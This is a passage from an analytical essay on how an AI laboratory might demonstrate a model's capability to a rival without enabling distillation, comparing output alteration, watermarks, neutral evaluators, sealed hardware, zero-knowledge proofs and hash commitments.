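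In the simplest version, which ignores differences between questions, a distiller that collects *T* outputs from each of *K* accounts gets only *T* different outputs instead of *KT*. The theoretical bound on how much worse the student does on new data than on its training data is then proportional to 1/√*T* instead of 1/√(*KT*). With 200 outputs from each of 50 accounts, the distiller gets 200 different outputs instead of 10,000, and the bound is about seven times as large. Diao and colleagues report that students also did worse in experiments with images, mathematics and programming.

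This would suit a company that sells access to millions of customers, but it does not help in a demonstration, where a single rival asks all the questions through one channel.

### What remains after reinforcement learning

A serious rival will do more than train its model to imitate outputs. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on traces altered by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%.

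After imitation alone, the students trained on altered traces did worse than one trained on normal traces. Once all of them had also gone through reinforcement learning, those trained on the two milder alterations almost caught up, and they beat a student trained with reinforcement learning but no imitation. Only the 86% cut did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher too weak to be worth copying.

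This makes sense if imitation mainly supplies the first successes that reinforcement learning builds on. Javaheri and colleagues found that imitation makes a model more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, even when it improves average accuracy less than reinforcement learning does. A student trained on somewhat garbled traces probably makes more mistakes but may still sometimes try the right approach.

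The student in this experiment was tiny, and nobody has published the same test with a large one. But reinforcement learning worked better on large models in DeepSeek's experiments, so a rival that can afford to train a large student might repair the damage more easily. Ding et al., Ma et al. and Hartman et al. all measured their students before any reinforcement learning, so the damage they report could also be temporary.

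### Why alteration makes a demonstration less convincing

A commercial provider can accept slightly worse outputs if that keeps competitors from distilling its model. But a demonstrator wants its outputs to show how good its model is, and a sceptical rival can't tell a deliberately degraded output from the work of a weak model.

Suppose the rival thinks the model is equally likely to be strong or no better than its own. A strong model would solve 90% of the rival's problems and a weak one 30%. Each correct answer triples the odds that the model is strong, and each wrong one divides them by seven. On average, a strong model needs about 9 questions to bring the odds to 1,000 to 1. Now suppose that alteration reduces its success rate by 30%, to 63%, as in Javaheri and colleagues' middle setting. Each correct answer then only about doubles the odds, and the model needs about 30 questions. The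 demonstrator would therefore have to reveal more than three times as many outputs to reach the same odds, even if the rival knows exactly how much the alteration lowers the success rate. If the rival doesn't know, it may conclude that 63% is the best the model can do.

Telling the rival about the alteration doesn't solve this, because the demonstrator could then blame every failure on the alteration, and a weak laboratory could use the same excuse. Keeping quiet is even riskier, since a rival that notices the deleted sentences or repeated phrases has reason to doubt everything else it saw.

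Rewriting the traces leaves the answers intact, so it doesn't lower the score. But in Ma and colleagues' experiment, a large model did the rewriting, so a rival would have been judging that model as much as the teacher. If the answers alone are convincing, the demonstrator can leave the traces out, which reveals less than showing edited ones.

Programs and proofs leave even less room for alteration, because the answer is itself the text the rival wants to read. Methods that rewrite only the reasoning leave the program unchanged, and changing the program enough to harm a student model could also stop the program from working.

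### Secretly altering outputs for suspected distillers

In their September advisory, the three US security agencies recommended that developers covertly alter the outputs they give to suspected distillers. The appeal is that a distiller would notice a closed account right away, but may not notice subtly worse training data until it has trained a model on it.

Providers already make some changes without telling users. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that Anthropic's service adds made-up tool definitions to some sessions to defend against distillation.

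If a provider alters outputs only for suspected distillers, most of the accounts affected may belong to ordinary customers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detection system catches 90% of distillers but also flags 1% of ordinary customers. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers, so about 92% of the accounts receiving altered outputs would belong to ordinary customers. Resellers that mix distillers' requests with genuine ones make distillers even harder to identify.

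A customer who secretly gets worse answers may build faulty software or rely on bad medical information. Unlike a customer whose account is closed, they don't know what has happened and so can't complain. Other customers also have reason to worry, since they can't be sure they aren't under suspicion. Diao and colleagues' method avoids this harm because it treats every account the same way and needs no list of suspects.

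A demonstrator knows who the rival is, so it needn't worry about harming innocent customers. But secretly spoiling the outputs would conflict with its aim of convincing the rival that its model is strong.

### Watermarks

A watermark leaves the outputs useful for training but lets the owner later show that someone copied them. Ma and colleagues insert an arbitrary association between two expressions into 10% of the teacher's traces. A student trained on the traces learns the association, so the owner can test a suspected student by giving it the first expression and checking whether it responds with the second.

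With 20 test questions, this method identified students trained on the marked traces in at least 99% of trials and wrongly flagged models that hadn't trained on the teacher's traces in at most 2%. An older method based on replacing words with synonyms flagged almost every model, whether or not it had trained on the traces. Paraphrasing the traces didn't remove Ma and colleagues' watermark, and the students trained on the paraphrases did worse at mathematics.

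This kind of evidence could support a lawsuit or show that the rival broke an agreement not to train on the outputs, and the prospect might deter some copying. But as Diao and colleagues point out, it doesn't prevent distillation. It is also unclear whether the 40 or so marked traces in a 400-question demonstration would be enough for a student to learn the association. The owner must also be able to query the suspected model, which it can't do if the rival keeps it private.

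## Whether strength can be proved without showing the outputs

A demonstrator can withhold the model's text instead of altering it, and release only the result. For example, a neutral evaluator could report a score, or a cryptographic proof could certify one. The rival would then have almost nothing to train on, but it would also have less evidence for judging whether to believe the result.

### What a score gives away

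A score on 400 questions can take 401 values, from 0 to 400, so it carries at most

$$\log_2 401 \approx 8.6 \text{ bits}.$$

If the model writes 5,000 tokens per question, the transcripts come to two million tokens of training text.

| What the rival receives from a 400-question test | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One total score | 8.6 bits |
| A mark for every question | 400 bits |
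| Answers that are whole numbers from 0 to 999 | About 4,000 bits |
| Transcripts of 5,000 tokens each | 2 million tokens, or about 33 million bits |

The last figure is an upper limit that assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Even if only 1% of it were real information, the transcripts would contain nearly 40,000 times as much information as the score.

Marks for the rival's own attempts are still dangerous, because they can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A rival might reasonably ask for its own model to take the same test for comparison. If that model makes 16 attempts at each of the 400 questions and every attempt is marked, the rival receives 6,400 rewards. Luo and colleagues' student model gained 8.9 points from ordinary reinforcement learning with that many attempts.

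This matters most for essays and proofs, which the rival may be unable to mark on its own. Letting the rival's model try each question only once, and reporting only the total score, removes most of the danger.

### A neutral evaluator

In the simplest arrangement, the rival writes secret questions with an answer key and gives them to an evaluator both sides accept. The demonstrator gives the evaluator access to its model. The evaluator runs the test, marks the answers, reports the score and deletes the transcripts. The rival knows that the questions are new and hard because it wrote them, so it mainly has to trust the evaluator.

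The UK's AI Security Institute already does something similar for the public. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, according to the institute, two AI models had solved its hardest hacking range, a practice network with no planted flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on December 1 with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. Organisations that follow this advice rely on the institute's word and don't need the models' transcripts. But the institute built the test itself and belongs to the British government, so a Chinese developer would be unlikely to accept it as neutral, just as the US government would be unlikely to accept a Chinese institute.

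A rival that doubts the evaluator can set a trap. Suppose it asks for a mark on every question and secretly gives 20 of them a wrong answer key. An honest evaluator would fail the model on these, because its answers wouldn't match the key. An evaluator that turns one failure in ten into a pass, to help the demonstrator, has a chance of

$$1-0.9^{20} = 88\%$$

of passing at least one of the 20 and giving itself away. The demonstrator loses almost nothing, since 400 marks are still useless as training text. The trap works for numerical answers but not for essays or proofs, which have no key.

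Even an honest evaluator may not know what it is testing. If the model runs on the demonstrator's servers, the evaluator sees only the replies, which human experts could have helped produce. Such help need not be intended to deceive. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presents the company's attempts at ten research problems that experts had set as a test for AI. Researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, and the internal model exchanged work with ChatGPT for checking and formatting, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. At least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. OpenAI disclosed the help and said it looked forward to discussing a more rigorous framework with the organisers.

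A score doesn't show how much of the work people did. A time limit helps, because no team of experts could answer 400 hard questions in an hour, but it doesn't help with problems that would take both the experts and the model days.

### The same test in a sealed machine

A sealed computer could replace the evaluator. Some processors encrypt their memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. When such a processor loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip.

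The two sides first agree on a test program and inspect it. Each then checks the signed fingerprint to confirm that the agreed program is the one running. The demonstrator sends in the model's parameters, and the rival sends in its questions and answer key, all encrypted. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else. Human experts can't help the model, because they never see the questions.

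Stephenson, Miller and colleagues propose using this kind of hardware to get around Arrow's paradox. AI agents inside it could examine an invention and bargain over the price. If they reached no deal, the hardware would delete what they had learned.

The demonstrator takes a larger risk here than in any other format, because the weights go into the machine. If the seal fails, the rival could get the whole model and not just some of its answers. The demonstrator would therefore want to keep the machine in its own building. But then the rival has to worry that the demonstrator could read its questions, since someone with physical access has the best chance of breaking the protection. Both also have to trust the manufacturer, and a Chinese laboratory may not trust an American chip. A leading model runs on many processors, so the two sides would have to seal a whole cluster and the connections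 inside it.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that addresses this kind of distrust. The design is meant to let one party check what another does with its computers, such as whether it is training models or only running them, but parts of it would suit a capability test. It keeps the components that both sides must trust as small as possible. It also separates recording evidence from evaluating it, and the evaluation happens on machines with no network connection. Evaluators see only random samples from records the owner committed to beforehand.

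The test program needs as much care as the hardware. If the rival may supply its own marking code, it could write code that ignores whether an answer is right and instead reports a piece of the transcript as a number between 0 and 400. Each run would leak about 8.6 bits of the transcript. If a token carries about two bits of information, a 5,000-token transcript contains 10,000 bits, and the rival would need nearly 1,200 runs to extract it. A demonstrator that allows only a few runs would therefore leak very little of the transcript this way.

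### A cryptographic proof of the score

A zero-knowledge proof would need neither the evaluator nor the sealed machine. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that, in the basic version, the two parties exchange messages repeatedly and the skeptical party grows more confident each time. If a party making a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each round, its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Newer versions compress the exchange into a single file that anyone can check.

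A provider could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint answered at least 320 of a given 400 questions correctly, while keeping the weights and the answers secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes the basic scheme. The provider publishes its benchmark results with a proof and a hash of the weights, which serves as the fingerprint. If it later sells access, it can attach a proof with the same hash to each answer, so customers can check that they are using the model that earned the score.

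Such proofs used to take too much computing to be practical for large models. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, cites an earlier preprint that gives 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a specific model wrote a specific reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the costs.

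| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | About 39 minutes |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 processor |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Overhead compared with ordinary use | About 72 times per processor, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

At that speed, one processor could prove two million tokens in about five hours. The proofs would fill about 37 gigabytes and take nine hours to check, if long transcripts need no more storage or checking time per token than short ones. A 72-fold overhead would be impractical for a service with millions of customers, but a demonstrator could easily handle it for a single test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs might also help to verify compliance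 with rules on the pace of AI development.

FlashProve certifies which model replied, but to prove a score while keeping the replies hidden, the demonstrator would also have to prove that they match the answer key. This should add little computing for numbers or multiple choice, because comparing two answers takes far less computing than running the model. It would be harder for programs, which the proof system would have to run, and for essays, which another model would have to mark. Length is also a limit. A similar system that the company Attestable announced in August 2026 handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time, and long agentic tasks can go far beyond that.

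A proof of this kind answers the suspicion of human help, since every token has to come from the committed weights. It doesn't automatically prevent repeated attempts. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, and the demonstrator runs it five times and proves only the best run, the apparent success rate rises to

$$1-0.7^{5} = 83\%.$$

The two sides must therefore agree beforehand on how the model gets its random numbers. The demonstrator must also commit to the weights before it sees the questions, because otherwise it could first train the model on those questions.

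Software can be wrong even when the mathematics behind it is right. Anthropic's team proved the main properties of its protocol in Lean, but it doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) studies such gaps in certificates of a model's accuracy or fairness, and looks for a certification design that a model can pass only if it has the certified property.

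### Google's secret quantum circuit

Google has used a zero-knowledge proof to back a surprising claim about a quantum circuit, though not about an AI model. In March 2026 its researchers announced a much more efficient way for future quantum computers to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much else. They kept the circuit secret and published a proof that they had it. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that this lets others verify the vulnerability "without providing a roadmap for bad actors". The proof certified that the circuit gave the right results on 9,024 random inputs and stayed within stated size limits.

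About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of an even better circuit, and Google's checking program accepted it, although the circuit was bogus. According to the proof, the circuit used no operations of a kind that it needed to work. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited bugs in Google's software. Google has since fixed them, and its scientific claim still stands, but until then a false proof could pass the same check as a real one. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs still require trust, but shift it from scientific experts to compilers, programming languages and cryptographers.

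The secret lasted about two months. Gidney, one of the Google researchers, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that André Schrottenloher, at the Inria research centre in Rennes, combined ideas from the Google team's earlier papers to build circuits that needed similar resources. Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly. The announcement drew attention to the problem and showed that a solution existed. In a world with working quantum computers, criminals could also have learned from it whom to threaten.

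Schrottenloher worked from published papers and got nothing from the proof, so the zero-knowledge part worked as intended. A model's skill should also be harder to rebuild than a single circuit, because it is spread over billions of parameters and took a long training run to produce. The bugs should worry a demonstrator more, because a rival that remembers them could reasonably refuse to accept any proof until its own experts have spent months examining the software that checks it.

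### Answers committed now and opened later

The fingerprint, or hash, in these schemes is useful by itself. A hash function turns any file into a short string. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a second file with the same string. A demonstrator can publish the hash of its model's answers now and the answers themselves next year. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the answers haven't changed.

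Scientists did much the same before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force").

Until the commitment is opened, the rival has only a hash, typically 256 bits long, from which no model can learn anything. The rival also has no evidence of strength, because the hash doesn't reveal whether the answer behind it is any good. A commitment therefore delays both the leak of training data and the evidence of strength. This is worthwhile if the answers lose their value as training data faster than their value as evidence. A solution to a problem that nobody else could solve in 2026 would still be impressive in 2027, when the rival's own model might have caught up and have little to learn from it.

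Short answers need extra protection. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the rival can hash all thousand possibilities and see which one matches. The demonstrator prevents this by adding a long random string to the answer before hashing, and publishes that string when it reveals the answer.

A dishonest demonstrator could publish many commitments and open only the ones that turn out well. For ten yes-or-no predictions, 1,024 commitments cover every combination of answers, so one of them will be entirely right. The rival should therefore insist on a single commitment to all the answers and on choosing which ones the demonstrator opens. Even then, a hash doesn't show whether a model or a person wrote the answers.

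### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

Sometimes the rival can check the result directly. In 1535 the Italian mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior held a contest in which each set the other 30 problems. Fior's teacher had found a way to solve one kind of cubic equation and taught it to him, so Fior set only problems of that kind. Tartaglia had heard that Fior had a rule. He found one himself shortly before the deadline and solved all 30 problems. He won the contest and kept his method secret.

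One equation of this kind is

$$x^3+6x=20.$$

The answer is 2, and anyone can confirm that 8 + 12 = 20 without knowing how to find it. Tartaglia's rule gives the same number in another form:

$$x=\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}+10}-\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}-10}.$$

A good mathematician could probably work out the rule from a few answers written like this, but would learn nothing about it from the number 2. So a demonstrator should give the answer in the plainest form that the rival can still check.

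Tartaglia couldn't have chosen only problems he was able to solve, because his opponent, Fior, set them. Tartaglia's method got out because Gerolamo Cardano persuaded him to reveal it in 1539, under a promise of secrecy. Cardano published it in 1545, after learning that Fior's teacher had found it before Tartaglia.

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 also showed what a hidden method could do, but OpenAI set the problems itself. It published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 families of results, by an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Many of the proofs have a Lean version, which a rival can check by computer without trusting OpenAI. Human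 experts have to check the others, and OpenAI said that some of those proofs might contain errors.

The figure of 4,000 matters because it makes it harder for OpenAI to report only successes. In August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If each family corresponds to one problem, readers can estimate from the October figures that the model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. A rival would still want to know how OpenAI picked the 4,000. In September, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI laboratories to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing private models on hard mathematics problems altogether.

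OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but the papers are a much larger source of text. If the papers average 15,000 tokens each, they total about 11 million, over five times as many as the transcripts of a 400-question test. Like the Navier–Stokes proof, the papers contain little of the search that produced them, though a student model could still learn techniques from them.

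A demonstrator that wanted to keep its proofs secret could combine two of these methods. Bischoff explains that researchers can build a zero-knowledge proof for any proof that someone can verify. A laboratory could therefore show that it has a Lean proof of a famous theorem without letting anyone read it. This would not have suited OpenAI, which wanted to share its results with mathematicians, but it would suit a laboratory that only wanted to convince a rival. The rival still would not know whether the model or a person had found the proof.

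### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed far less about their discoveries in cryptography. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

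Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told journalists that a discovery about algorithms in current use was "new" and "valid". He wouldn't identify the algorithms either. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

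This worked because the companies could confide in the US government, which could pass the information on to an ally that already trusted it. A rival such as China can't examine anything for itself. It has only the claims of two American companies and two allied governments, all of which might benefit from looking stronger than they are.

The companies' actions are better evidence for a rival than their statements. Both are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which would be an expensive way to support a bluff. But the move would also make sense if they only expected such weaknesses to be found soon, so it is weak evidence of what their models can already do.

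A rival that wanted proof could ask for a contest like Tartaglia's. It would create a new key for an algorithm it suspects is weak, and the demonstrator would try to recover the secret part. The answer would be a single number that the rival could check quickly and that would not reveal the method. However, success would show which algorithm is weak, which the two companies and both governments have withheld. The demonstrator might also be unable to recover the key, since a weakness that poses no immediate threat may take too much computation to use against a real key.

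### What the rival's questions reveal

The rival also risks revealing information through the questions it asks in a test. If a state devotes 100 of its 400 questions to protecting a particular type of power station, whoever reads them learns what it is worried about. Its hardest questions also show where its own models fail.

Questions that leak in advance also spoil the test. Suppose the demonstrator obtains 100 of the 400 questions and trains its model on them. A model that would have solved half of the test now solves all of those 100 and half of the other 300, so it scores 62.5% instead of 50%. The rival couldn't detect this from the score alone, but it could write some questions at the last minute and compare the model's results on those with its results on the rest.

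Zero-knowledge proofs do little to keep the rival's questions secret. The demonstrator has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof, so it normally sees every one. Committing to the weights beforehand stops it from training on the questions before the test, but not from reading them. A neutral evaluator can keep the questions secret only if it runs the model on its own computers, so the demonstrator has to trust it with the weights. Sealed hardware protects both sides' secrets best, as long as the seal holds.

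The rival can also hide its real questions among decoys. If 40 of the 400 questions are real and it gets a mark for each one, it can privately work out the score on those 40, but with a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 5 for the full test. It may do better to ask about published problems that need the same skills as the ones it cares about, though it then has to judge how far success on those would carry over to its own problems.
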